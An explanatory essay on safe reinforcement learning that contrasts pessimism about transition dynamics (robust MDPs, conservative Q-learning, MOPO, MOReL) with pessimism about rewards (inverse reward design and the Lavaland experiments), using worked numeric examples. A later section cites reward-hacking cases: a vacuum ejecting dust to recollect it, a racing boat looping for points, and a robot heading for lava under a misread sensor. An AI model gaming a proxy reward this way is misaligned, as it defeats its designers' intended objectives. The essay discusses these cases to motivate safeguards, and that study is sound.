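# Pessimism About Rewards and Pessimism About Dynamics in Safe Reinforcement Learning

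## What an agent can be wrong about: consequences and objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience which actions earn a high score. Safe reinforcement learning deals with settings where a bad action does real harm, such as a hospital ward, a farm that can lose its crop, or a place where a robot works among people. The agent rarely has complete information in these settings. A common response is pessimism, which means choosing actions by a low estimate of their outcomes instead of the average.

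An agent can be wrong about what its actions will cause. It can also be wrong about what its designers want, in which case it may predict every consequence correctly and still do the wrong thing. Robust Markov decision processes and conservative Q-learning protect an agent against wrong predictions. Inverse reward design protects it against a wrong objective by treating the written objective as evidence of the intended one.

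### The Markov decision process

Both errors can be described in the field's standard model, the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines one by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the transition dynamics P and the reward function r. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the score the agent receives for that step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action.

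A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may draw on the whole history of states and actions so far, though the simplest policies assign one action to each state and keep to it. A run under a policy yields a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return:

return = r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its undiscounted value. The quantity 1 − γ can also be read as the chance, at each step, that the process stops and yields no more reward. Because outcomes are partly random, the return is too, so the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over all possible runs.

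The transition dynamics P and the reward function r can both be written as tables of numbers, but they come from different places. The dynamics are a fact about the world, which someone with enough measurements could check. The reward function defines what the agent is to pursue, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the formalism does not specify where it comes from. In practice, a designer writes it down or trains a model to supply it, so the agent receives a proxy reward that may differ from the reward function the designer intended.

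### Chance and ignorance

*Safe RL*, a set of lecture slides (Petrik, 2023), uses the example of a farm that must decide which pesticide to spray and how much. Temperature and rain vary from season to season, and more study will not remove that variation. How the pests respond to the pesticide stays the same from year to year, but the farmer does not know what that response is. Learning it is slow because each trial takes a year, and a failed crop can be a catastrophe.

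Machine-learning researchers call the weather's kind of uncertainty, which comes from chance, aleatoric, and the pesticide's kind, which comes from ignorance, epistemic. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) stresses the importance of this distinction. Which kind an uncertainty is can depend on the model used to describe it. A coin toss normally counts as chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the standard objection that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result correctly more than half the time.

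Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that the distinction between chance and ignorance is too simple for machine learning, where researchers have attached several different mathematical quantities to each word. That is a fair criticism of how people measure a model's uncertainty, but it matters less in a Markov decision process, where the distinction has a fairly definite meaning. Rigter (2022) explains that meaning in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Chance is the variation that would remain if the agent knew the process perfectly. Ignorance is not knowing which process the agent is in, and it can concern the transition dynamics, the reward function or both.

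### The road and the short cut

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal. Taking the road incurs a penalty of 4, for a return of 6. A shortcut incurs a penalty of only 1 but crosses a patch of unfamiliar ground. If nothing is wrong there, the shortcut returns 9. The trip is short, so we ignore discounting.

Suppose first that the robot is unsure of the dynamics. It may slip on the strange ground, which would ruin the trip and make the total return −20. Two models of the ground fit the robot's evidence: a mild model with a weight of 0.9, in which the chance of a slip is 0.02, and a slippery model with a weight of 0.1, in which the chance is 0.30. The short cut has an expected return of 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × (−20) = 8.42 under the mild model and 0.70 × 9 + 0.30 × (−20) = 0.3 under the slippery model. The road returns 6 under either model.

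One old way to make such a choice, which Bickford Smith and colleagues trace to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, is to average over one's beliefs. The short cut's average is 0.9 × 8.42 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 7.61. This is more than 6, so the robot crosses.

John von Neumann and Abraham Wald stand behind the rival tradition, which prepares for the worst. The agent collects every model it regards as plausible into an uncertainty set, finds the lowest expected return that each policy could have anywhere in the set, and picks the policy for which this lowest figure is highest:

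choose the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all models m in the set, of the expected return of π under m.

Grand-Clément describes this as a game against an adversary who picks the model. The calculation does not use the weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The worst case is 0.3 for the short cut and 6 for the road, so the robot takes the road. Rigter notes the usual objection that such an agent may perform worse in the vast majority of cases in order to do better in a highly unlikely one. In the example, there is a 90% chance that the road yields 2.42 less than the short cut would have.

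The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome over the worst fraction of cases, and it lies between the overall average and the worst case. The worst tenth contains only the slippery model, so the CVaR of crossing is 0.3. The worst fifth is half slippery and half mild, which gives a CVaR of 4.36, and the robot still takes the road. Over the worst half, the CVaR rises to about 6.80 and the robot crosses. The robot switches when the fraction is about a third. When the fraction includes all cases, CVaR equals the plain average.

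With so few cases the calculation needs care. Petrik gives the formula

CVaR_α(x) = the largest value, over all z, of z − (1/α) × E[max(z − x, 0)],

where x is the uncertain return, α is the fraction and E is the average. He warns that a popular simplification, the average of every outcome at or below the cut-off for the worst fraction, goes wrong for discrete outcomes. In the example, the cut-off for the worst fifth is 8.42. Both models lie at or below it, so the simplification yields 7.61 and sends the robot across the ground.

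All these figures compare the expected returns of whole models, which already average over chance. A robot could also be averse to chance itself. Suppose it knew for certain that the slip chance was 0.02. The worst tenth of its crossings would contain every slip and four safe crossings for each slip, with an average return of 3.2. A robot that judged by that average would take the road even though it had nothing left to learn about the slip chance. Ignorance about which model is true does not average out over many trips. A thousand crossings will average near 8.42 or near 0.3, depending on the true model. They will not average 7.61, which is the mean of those two returns weighted by the robot's beliefs.

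Suppose instead that the crossing always succeeds, but the robot is unsure what reward the ground should carry. Its designers never thought about such ground, so the proxy reward scores it at 0. That may be what they want, or the ground may be a newly sown bed, and they would have scored the damage at −15 if they had thought of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a designer who expects only grass and dirt builds a robot that later encounters lava. The robot's reward posterior, which is its probability distribution over possible reward functions given evidence about the designers' intent, assigns a probability of 0.9 to a score of 0 and 0.1 to a score of −15. The short cut then returns 9 or −6, with an average of 7.5.

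| | Road | Short cut, dynamics version | Short cut, reward version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely case (weight 0.9) | 6 | 8.42 | 9 |
| Worst case (weight 0.1) | 6 | 0.3 | −6 |
| Average | 6 | 7.61 | 7.5 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 6 | 4.36 | 1.5 |

In both versions, a robot that averages takes the short cut, while a robot that plans for the worst takes the road. The averaging robot's reward posterior makes it little more cautious because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe, maximising the average return under a distribution over rewards is the same as planning with the mean reward. A robot certain that the ground was worth −1.5 would also calculate 7.5 and make the same choice.

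### Each robot in the other's trouble

So far the two problems look like one problem with different numbers. They come apart when the robots change places.

Take a robot that plans for the worst about the dynamics and accepts its reward function as written, and put it in front of the sown bed. Suppose that test drives have already established that the ground is firm, so that its uncertainty set holds a single model, in which the crossing succeeds. The ground's value of 0 is a fixed input to the calculation, and no amount of pessimism about slipping will alter it. The worst case for the short cut is therefore 9, and the robot crosses. If the designers did care about the bed, the true return is −6. (Without the test drives, the robot might have kept to the road for fear of a slip, and spared the bed by luck.)

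The opposite robot plans for the worst case over possible reward functions but trusts its model of the world. This caution doesn't help on the slippery ground, because the designers clearly want the robot to reach the goal undamaged. It accepts the slip chance of 0.02, calculates an expected return of 8.42 for crossing, and crosses. If the true chance is 0.30, crossing has an expected return of 0.3, compared with a safe 6 by road. Both robots planned for the worst case, but over sets of possibilities that didn't include the error they actually faced.

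The two errors also differ in whether experience corrects them. If the chance of slipping is 0.30, a robot that crosses the slippery ground every day has less than a 3 per cent chance of getting through ten crossings without a fall, so it will soon have evidence that its estimate of 0.02 is wrong. Daily trips over the sown bed provide no such correction, because each one confirms that the ground is firm and adds another 9 to the robot's log.

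Rigter describes ignorance as the kind of uncertainty that more data can reduce. Whether more data reduces uncertainty about rewards depends on what the agent observes. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, where one action earns 1 at every step and the other earns 0, but the agent does not know which is which. If its history includes only states and actions, the best it can do is choose each action with equal probability, which guarantees an expected return of 5 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9. If its history also includes rewards, it can identify the better action after one try, and the expected return rises to 9.5. The agent in this example observes the true rewards, whereas the robot on the sown bed observes rewards from the proxy.

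Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a related result about prediction. In his construction, a hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, fixes the correct label in one region, but all the training examples come from a second region, where the labels are fair coin flips. Even a million more examples from the second region would give no information about the bit, while one example from the first would determine it. Young concludes that an uncertainty can be called reducible only with respect to a specified way of gathering data. The theorem concerns labels, so it applies to rewards only by analogy, though the analogy is close. More crossings correspond to more examples from the second region, and a word from the designers to an example from the first.

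The analogy does not cleanly separate dynamics from rewards. A robot that learns from a fixed log of road trips will not learn about slipping on other ground from a longer log of the same kind, so someone has to test a wheel on that ground.

In both versions, planning for the worst kept the robot off the strange ground, provided that it doubted the right thing, and the robot never consulted anybody. To defer, it would also have to ask a person, let a person act, or accept a person's correction instead of following its own plan. A robot unsure of its footing could perhaps learn as much from a friction sensor as from its designers. A robot unsure what its designers want can also take the road without consulting them, though it would seem to need them to resolve its doubt. This leaves open which kind of doubt deference to people requires.

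## Guarding against wrong predictions: robust planning and conservative offline learning

The robot at the edge of the strange ground was given two models, each with a stated chance of slipping. In practice, an agent has to estimate its transition dynamics from data, which may be scarce. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities and that estimates of them are often far from accurate. An agent that treats its estimates as exact may choose a plan that performs well only if those estimates are correct.

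Robust Markov decision processes replace the single estimate with an uncertainty set. The idea goes back to the 1970s. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui independently worked out its standard form about thirty years later.

### From counts to an uncertainty set

Nilim and El Ghaoui's conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, starts from an experiment. Someone tries each action in each state and counts where it leads. The uncertainty set then keeps every list of probabilities p that would have made those counts reasonably likely:

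𝒫(s, a) = all p for which Σ f(s′) log( f(s′) / p(s′) ) ≤ c.

Here f(s′) is the observed frequency of next state s′, the sum is over next states, and c is a cut-off the designer chooses to reach a desired confidence level. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose the robot builds such a set from its own crossings, using the usual 95% confidence cut-off of about 1.92 divided by the number of crossings. As before, a safe crossing returns 9, a slip returns −20, and the road returns 6.

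| Crossings | Slips | Highest slip chance in the set | Worst-case return | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.175 | 3.9 | Road |
| 50 | 1 | 0.085 | 6.5 | Short cut |
| 500 | 10 | 0.035 | 8.0 | Short cut |

A robot that has made ten crossings without slipping keeps to the road, while one that has slipped once in fifty crossings chooses to cross. (The approximation behind the cut-off is rough for only ten crossings, but a more exact method would also leave a wide set.) The pessimism fades as evidence comes in, because the set leaves out slip chances that the counts make implausible. This partly answers the complaint that worst-case planning gives too much weight to remote possibilities.

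Grand-Clément notes that if the procedure for building sets captures the true dynamics 95% of the time, then the chosen policy's true expected return will be no lower than the worst-case return at least 95% of the time. An agent that averages over its beliefs has no such guarantee unless its beliefs are right, and Nilim and El Ghaoui object that the Bayesian approach needs perfect knowledge of the prior distribution over transition matrices. Designers of a hospital system rarely have that knowledge, though they may well have counts of observed transitions.

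### The robust Bellman equation

A crossing is a single decision, but most problems involve a long series of them. The ordinary method assigns each state a value v(s), the highest expected return available from there. The Bellman equation ties these values together:

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

The best action is the one with the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The robust version puts a minimum inside the maximum:

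v(s) = max over a of { min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ] }.

For each action, the inner step shifts as much probability towards low-value next states as the uncertainty set allows. The outer step then picks the action with the highest expected value under these shifted probabilities.

An algorithm can solve the equation by starting from any guess at the values, computing the right-hand side in every state, replacing the guess with the results, and repeating. Grand-Clément proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, forty-four rounds cut that error to under 1% of its starting size.

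The algorithm must find the inner minimum for every state and action in every round, which could take a lot of computation. For sets built from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Nilim and El Ghaoui reduce each minimum to a search over one number. Planning over N steps to an accuracy of ε then takes more computation than ordinary planning only by a factor that grows like log(N/ε), and they conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost".

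Iyengar also proves that a best robust policy can depend only on the current state. The robot therefore cannot raise its worst-case return by remembering how earlier crossings went, and the equation includes no reward for testing the ground with one wheel. The robot's uncertainty set shrinks only if someone collects more counts and rebuilds it.

### Why nature chooses separately in each state

The equation takes its minimum separately for each state and action. This is valid only if nature, the imagined adversary, can choose the probabilities for one state and action without limiting its choices for the others. This property is called rectangularity because the uncertainty set contains every combination of the permitted probabilities, just as a rectangle contains every pairing of a permitted horizontal position with a permitted vertical position.

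*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) defines two kinds of rectangular set. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, nature chooses separately for each action in each state, as in the equation above. In an s-rectangular set, nature chooses separately for each state, but one choice may apply to several actions in that state. The agent can then gain by randomising, because no single choice need be the worst for every action. In one of Grand-Clément's two-action examples, the best policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

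Iyengar calls rectangularity "a sort of independence assumption" and makes it because the recursion depends on it. The value v(s′) must give the worst-case return from s′ as a single number, regardless of nature's earlier choices. No such number exists if those choices restrict nature's later ones. In that case, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard in general.

The assumption can make an agent too cautious. Suppose the short cut crosses a clay field and then a sandy one. The robot slips on clay with probability 0.30 when it is wet and 0.02 when it is dry, and on sand with probability 0.02 when it is wet and 0.30 when it is dry. The robot doesn't know whether the fields are wet or dry, but both are in the same condition. Either way, it gets through with probability 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686, for an expected return of about −0.1. A rectangular set also allows wet clay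 next to dry sand, which lowers the probability of getting through to 0.49 and the expected return to about −5.8. If the only alternative is a detour with a return of −2, a robot that plans with the rectangular set takes the detour, even though wet clay and dry sand cannot occur together.

According to Li and colleagues, the uncertainty sets that make the best statistical use of limited data are often not rectangular, and a planner that enlarges them to fit the recursion may get a policy that performs poorly on new data. Iyengar grants that assuming rectangularity is not always appropriate and is particularly troublesome over infinite horizons, but shows that the effects are not serious if the agent keeps to stationary policies, which follow the same rule at every step. Nilim and El Ghaoui build their sets assuming that the true probabilities stay fixed, then solve the easier problem in which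 nature may change them at every step. With discounting, the difference between the two problems' answers shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows.

These shortcuts all err on the side of caution. The enlarged set contains the original one, so the worst-case guarantee still holds, but the agent gives up some return.

### Learning from a fixed log

An agent cannot count every action in every state when a state is a camera image or a patient's full medical history, so it has to generalise from the cases it has, usually with a neural network. Trial and error may also be ruled out in settings such as healthcare and driving, where collecting new experience is expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the alternative. The agent trains on a fixed log of states, actions, next states and rewards, which an earlier "behaviour policy" produced,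 and acts only once training is over.

Many such agents learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, repeatedly moves each estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Taking the maximum over actions leads to overestimation when the log doesn't cover all of them. Suppose a state offers ten actions that never appear in the log. The true value of each is 0, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. With two actions the figure would be 0.56, and with a hundred about 2.51. An agent that follows the maximum will choose the action whose value the network overestimates most.

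The error then spreads, because the inflated maximum becomes part of the target for the preceding state. If every state has ten such actions, all leading to the same next state, and adds new errors of the same size, the estimates settle where v = 1.54 + 0.9v, which gives a value of 15.4 even though no action earns any reward.

An agent that can act in its environment would try the overrated action, get no reward and lower its estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline agent cannot make that correction.

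This is a stronger argument for pessimism than the example of the robot on the road. In that example, planning for the worst gave up return in the likely case to avoid a large loss in an unlikely one, and a reasonable person could decline the trade. Here, taking the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high, so a lower estimate can be more accurate than the raw one and can also raise the average return. An agent with the right prior could remove this bias by shrinking each estimate towards the prior, but few designers have a trustworthy prior for the errors of a neural network.

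### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues add two terms to the usual training objective. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, chooses the Q-function that minimises

α × [ average of Q(s, a) for actions from μ − average of Q(s, a) for actions from the log ] + ½ × average of ( Q(s, a) − target )².

All the averages are over states in the log. The first term lowers the estimates for actions drawn from μ, a distribution representing the actions the agent would choose. The middle term is subtracted, so minimising the objective raises the estimates for actions that the behaviour policy took. The last term is the usual one, which fits the estimates to the targets. The number α sets the weight of the first two terms relative to the last.

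In the simplest case, μ is the agent's current policy. Kumar and colleagues mostly test a version in which μ shifts towards the actions with the highest current estimates, and the first term becomes log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smoothed form of the maximum. This term lowers the highest estimates most, and those are the most likely to be too high.

If the Q-function is a plain table, setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows the size of each push:

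Q(s, a) = target − α × ( μ(a) / β(a) − 1 ),

where β(a) is the frequency of action a in the log at that state. Say the log's drivers took the road nine times in ten and the short cut once, while the agent's policy reverses those proportions. Let the targets be the true values, 6 and 9, and let α = 1. The short cut loses 0.9/0.1 − 1 = 8 and falls to 1. The road gains 0.89 and rises to 6.89. The road now looks better, so the agent's next policy moves back towards it. With α = 0.1 the short cut would keep an estimate of 8.2 and the agent would go on preferring it.

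CQL gives a lower bound on the value of the agent's policy, but not on the value of each action. It can overestimate a single action, typically one that is common in the log. Here it estimates the road's value as 6.89, when the true value is 6. The policy's value is an average over the actions it takes. Its true value is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7, and CQL estimates it as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6.89, or about 1.6. Kumar and colleagues prove that, when μ is the policy and α is large enough, this estimated average is with high probability at or below the policy's true value in every state in the log. Without the middle term, they can prove that every action's estimate is a lower bound, but the estimates are then much lower.

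The α that the proof requires falls as the log grows, so CQL can become less pessimistic with more data, as the robust planner does. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action appears at least once in each recorded state, so it doesn't cover untried actions. It also covers only states in the log, and a deployed policy may reach others. Kumar and colleagues extend the proof from tables to linear models and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

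"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" also shows that, in the tabular case, CQL chooses the policy that maximises return in a model built from the log, minus a penalty. The penalty grows as the policy departs from the behaviour policy, which is how the drivers, doctors or programs recorded in the log acted. This result leads to a guarantee that, with high probability, the new policy will do no worse than the behaviour policy by more than a stated margin.

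Kumar and colleagues tested whether overestimation matters in practice by comparing predicted with actual returns on logs from a simulated one-legged hopping robot. One common safeguard is to train several Q-functions and use the lowest estimate. On a log of middling quality, this method's prediction was too high by about 26 trillion with two Q-functions and by 885,000 with twenty. On the same log, CQL's prediction was too low by 7.5, or by 157 without the middle term. BEAR, an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the log, came within 4.3 on that log but overestimated by about 1,400 on another. Only CQL underestimated returns on all three logs tested.

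CQL improved returns most when the log mixed good and bad behaviour. On a benchmark where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100, CQL scored 91.1 on a simulated two-legged walking task after training on a mixture of random and expert runs, while the best other method scored 2.7. In the largest mazes, CQL scored about 15 and every other method scored 0. On logs from a single policy, it had little or no advantage. Trained on 1% of the recorded play for the Atari game Q*bert, CQL scored 14,012, compared with 384 for the better of two other methods. Plain imitation of the log still scored higher on some tasks, such as twirling a pen with a robotic hand, where it scored 56.9 and the better version of CQL scored 40.3.

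These results date from 2020 and compare CQL with methods from about that time. They are good evidence that pessimism fixed a real problem in offline learning, but they don't show how CQL compares with offline methods from 2025 or 2026.

### Penalties inside a learned model

Other offline methods learn a model of the world from the log and use it to plan. Maximizing over predicted returns also causes problems here, because a planner that searches hard enough will find plans for which the model wrongly predicts a high return.

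MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimisation, is a method that Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues published in 2020. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state and the reward, and then plans with a reduced reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u estimates how wrong the model may be at that point, and λ sets how heavily the possible error is penalized. Suppose the model predicts a return of 9 for the short cut, and u sums to 2 over the unfamiliar ground. The short cut scores 7 when λ = 1, so the robot crosses, but only 5 when λ = 2, so the robot takes the road.

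MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi, Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues published the same year, uses a cut-off instead of a graded penalty. It also trains several models, and it treats a state and action as unknown when the models' predictions disagree by more than a set amount. In the planning model, any unknown pair sends the agent to an absorbing state, which it can never leave, with a large negative reward. The planner can therefore use known pairs without penalty and has a strong incentive to avoid unknown ones. If disagreement over the unfamiliar ground rises slightly past the cut-off, the short cut's return drops from 9 to a large negative value, whereas MOPO would only have made the penalty slightly larger.

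Both methods have proofs that relate performance in the cautious model to performance in the real world, provided that the estimate of the model's error is at least as large as the real error. In practice, MOPO takes u from the uncertainty its networks predict, and MOReL uses the disagreement between its networks. Either estimate may be too small, because networks trained on the same log can make the same errors while predicting little uncertainty. The twenty Q-functions that overshot by 885,000 are a reason not to rely on an ensemble to reveal its own errors.

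### The reward in the log

Robust planning and conservative offline learning doubt a prediction, and they take the reward as given. Levine and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a way to optimise "user-specified reward functions". Nilim and El Ghaoui fix the cost of each action in each state before the contest with nature begins. MOPO does subtract its penalty from the reward, but the penalty measures possible error in the model. A place that the model predicts well keeps its recorded reward almost in full, whatever the designers would think of it. (Robust processes with uncertain rewards do exist, and Grand-Clément treats them as a related model.)

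Iyengar assumes "without loss of generality" that the reward is certain. This is reasonable for his purposes because his reward may depend on the next state, so he can model a random payoff as part of the transition. But someone must still have specified the correct payoff for each outcome.

Conservative Q-learning explicitly accounts for noisy rewards. The error term in Kumar and colleagues' proofs includes a constant that depends on the variance of both the rewards and the transitions, divided by the square root of the number of observations. Suppose a faulty sensor adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 to each recorded reward. The average reward then has a standard error of 0.5 after 100 crossings and 0.05 after 10,000. A larger log reduces this error, and a larger α compensates for it while the log is still small.

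A wrong objective leaves no such trace in the log. On the sown bed, the recorded rewards are wrong but have no variance, so they don't make the method more cautious, and further crossings make it less so. The "true value" in the proofs is the expected sum of the proxy's rewards, so with a large enough log, CQL could give a valid lower bound of just under 9 for a trip that its designers would score at −6.

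## Guarding against wrong objectives: cautious planning over possible reward functions

A robot that plans using a valid lower bound on the wrong quantity will still cross the sown bed. To avoid this, its planning must account for uncertainty about the objective itself. The designers have to build in that uncertainty beforehand, because the robot's own trips will never produce it.

### Why experience does not correct an objective

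Suppose the robot considers several possible reward functions and records where each of its actions leads. The robot can't learn from this record which reward function is correct, because the way the world responds to its actions, such as how much it slips on the ground, doesn't depend on what the designers want. Each recorded transition has the same probability under every reward function, so by Bayes' rule the record cancels out of the reward posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) points out the same cancellation for an agent that learns by watching a person. The person's choices are evidence about their goals, but the probabilities of the transitions that follow cancel out.

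If the robot has a 0.02 chance of slipping on the sown bed, a thousand crossings will let it estimate that chance to within about one percentage point. The crossings won't change the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 that it gives to the bed's two possible scores.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm with this property for agents that do not know their dynamics in advance. The agent starts with a list of possible reward functions and a probability for each. In every round, it runs its current policy, scores the runs under each reward function, and adjusts the policy. The agent learns from practice what it can earn under each reward function, but the algorithm never changes the probabilities.

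Additional expert behaviour can rule out some of the possible reward functions. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, with an unfamiliar blue block to the left of the track's centre and an unfamiliar yellow one to the right. The agent first learned from an expert policy for a track with only the blue block, which kept to the right. Planning for the worst reward function consistent with that expert, the agent stayed in a narrow range near the centre and avoided both blocks. Huang and colleagues then added a second expert policy, for a track with only the yellow block, which also moved to the right. After learning from both, the agent ranged further right and passed the yellow block. The second expert gave it evidence that the yellow block was harmless, which more practice at balancing would not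 have provided.

The argument needs two qualifications. First, knowing the dynamics helps an agent interpret what people do. When a driver keeps to the road, the robot learns a good deal about the bed if the short cut is firm, but little if it is icy. Second, some experience includes human feedback, such as a gardener's shout. The argument holds for experience without such feedback, or for an agent that ignores it.

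Even so, it makes a stronger case for pessimism than anything about dynamics does. An agent that can safely act on a doubtful prediction can try the action and update instead of remaining cautious, but it has no such alternative when its objective is doubtful. Greater skill may even make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust so that it can collect more, and a boat in a racing game that loops in place for points instead of winning the race. Practice would make both better at earning the proxy reward.

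### The written reward as evidence

Nearly every such agent has at least one piece of evidence from a human, the reward function its designer wrote. Inverse reward design uses that function to infer which objectives the designer might have intended.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that rewards are linear. A trip ξ has a list of feature counts φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on dirt and on grass. A reward function is a list of weights w, one per feature, and the trip's reward is w · φ(ξ), the sum of each count times its weight.

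The designer has true weights w* in mind but cannot write them down exactly. She pictures a training environment M̃ and chooses proxy weights w̃ that should make the robot behave well there. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts that a robot would produce in M̃ if it followed w̃. (The model assumes a nearly optimal robot, for which a trip's probability rises exponentially with its proxy reward.) The likelihood of the proxy is then

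P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β w* · φ̃ ).

A designer is more likely to write a proxy reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment is good by her true standard. The parameter β measures how good she is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she writes proxies at random, and when β is large she almost always writes one of the best.

Bayes' rule turns this round and gives the reward posterior:

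P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp( β w · φ̃ ) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, the weight each reward function had before the robot received the proxy. Z(w) is the normalising constant, the sum of exp(β w · φ̃′) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ̃′ stands for the behaviour each proxy would have produced.

Suppose a training yard has a dirt path and a lawn but no flower bed. For simplicity, the designer can write only two proxies, one that sends the robot along the dirt and one that sends it over the lawn. She writes the dirt proxy. The robot's prior gives equal weight to three possible intentions, and β = 1.

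| Possible intention | Dirt route | Lawn route | Likelihood of the dirt proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers dirt, bed worth 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Prefers dirt, bed worth −15 | 6 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Prefers lawn, bed worth 0 | 4 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The first likelihood is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴), where the denominator is Z. Without Z, an intention that scored the two routes at 106 and 104 would far outweigh the others, although it expresses the same preference as the first row. Dividing by Z removes this advantage because Z grows by the same factor as the numerator.

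The first two rows tie because no trip in the yard touches a flower bed. The bed's count is zero in φ̃ and in every alternative φ̃′, so its weight is always multiplied by zero, and a weight of −15, 0 or +40 gives the proxy the same likelihood. A better designer wouldn't break the tie. With β = 5, the lawn intention falls below 1 in 40,000, but the first two rows remain equal. The robot's posterior about beds therefore equals its prior, even though the designer wrote 0 beside "bed".

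A designer who is thinking only of grass and dirt may give lava any weight, and all such weights explain the training behaviour equally well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the inference to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The designer's silence about lava doesn't support a similar conclusion, because nothing in her training environment gave her a reason to mention it.

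The normalising constant is hard to compute. Each proxy in the sum requires the robot to solve a planning problem, and there are usually infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first draws a finite sample of proxies, plans with each of them, and adds up the results, with the candidate w itself included in the sample. The second replaces the sum over proxies with one over trips:

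Z(w) = ( ∫ exp( w · φ(ξ) ) dξ )^β.

The second approximation turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. The robot computes how it would act in the training environment under the proxy reward, treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and infers which reward functions would explain the demonstrations. The more it trusts the designer, the larger β is. This approximation captures the main idea of the method, which is to use the proxy reward only as information about how to behave in the training environment.

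### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that used the proxy as written with robots that inferred a posterior and planned cautiously with it. For each robot, they measured the share of runs in which it touched lava.

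In the two easier conditions, the robot has ready-made terrain indicators. In the condition that tests for side effects, lava has its own indicator, which never switched on in training, so the proxy's weight on it is arbitrary. In the condition that tests for reward hacking, the robot has two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test map one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. A literal robot may head for the lava if the proxy relies on the sensor that reads it as the target. Under inverse reward design, the same weights on the other sensor are equally plausible, so the cautious robot goes to a target on which both sensors agree. The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal robot in both conditions.

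The two harder conditions have no lava indicator. Each terrain type produces noisy readings in 50 dimensions, and the designer forgets that lava exists. In one version, she scores 1,000 samples from the three terrains she remembers (+1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass) and fits a linear reward to the raw readings. These samples only loosely determine many of the 50 weights, so some reward functions that penalise lava fit about as well as the designer's own. The cautious robot avoided lava here too, with results close to those of the easier conditions.

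In the other version, a classifier first labels each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy scores the label. All the methods did much worse. The classifier has no label for lava, so it had a good chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target. The inference also had to use the classifier's output, which makes it harder to recover the uncertainty about the raw readings. Putting a classifier in front of the reward can therefore remove much of the protection.

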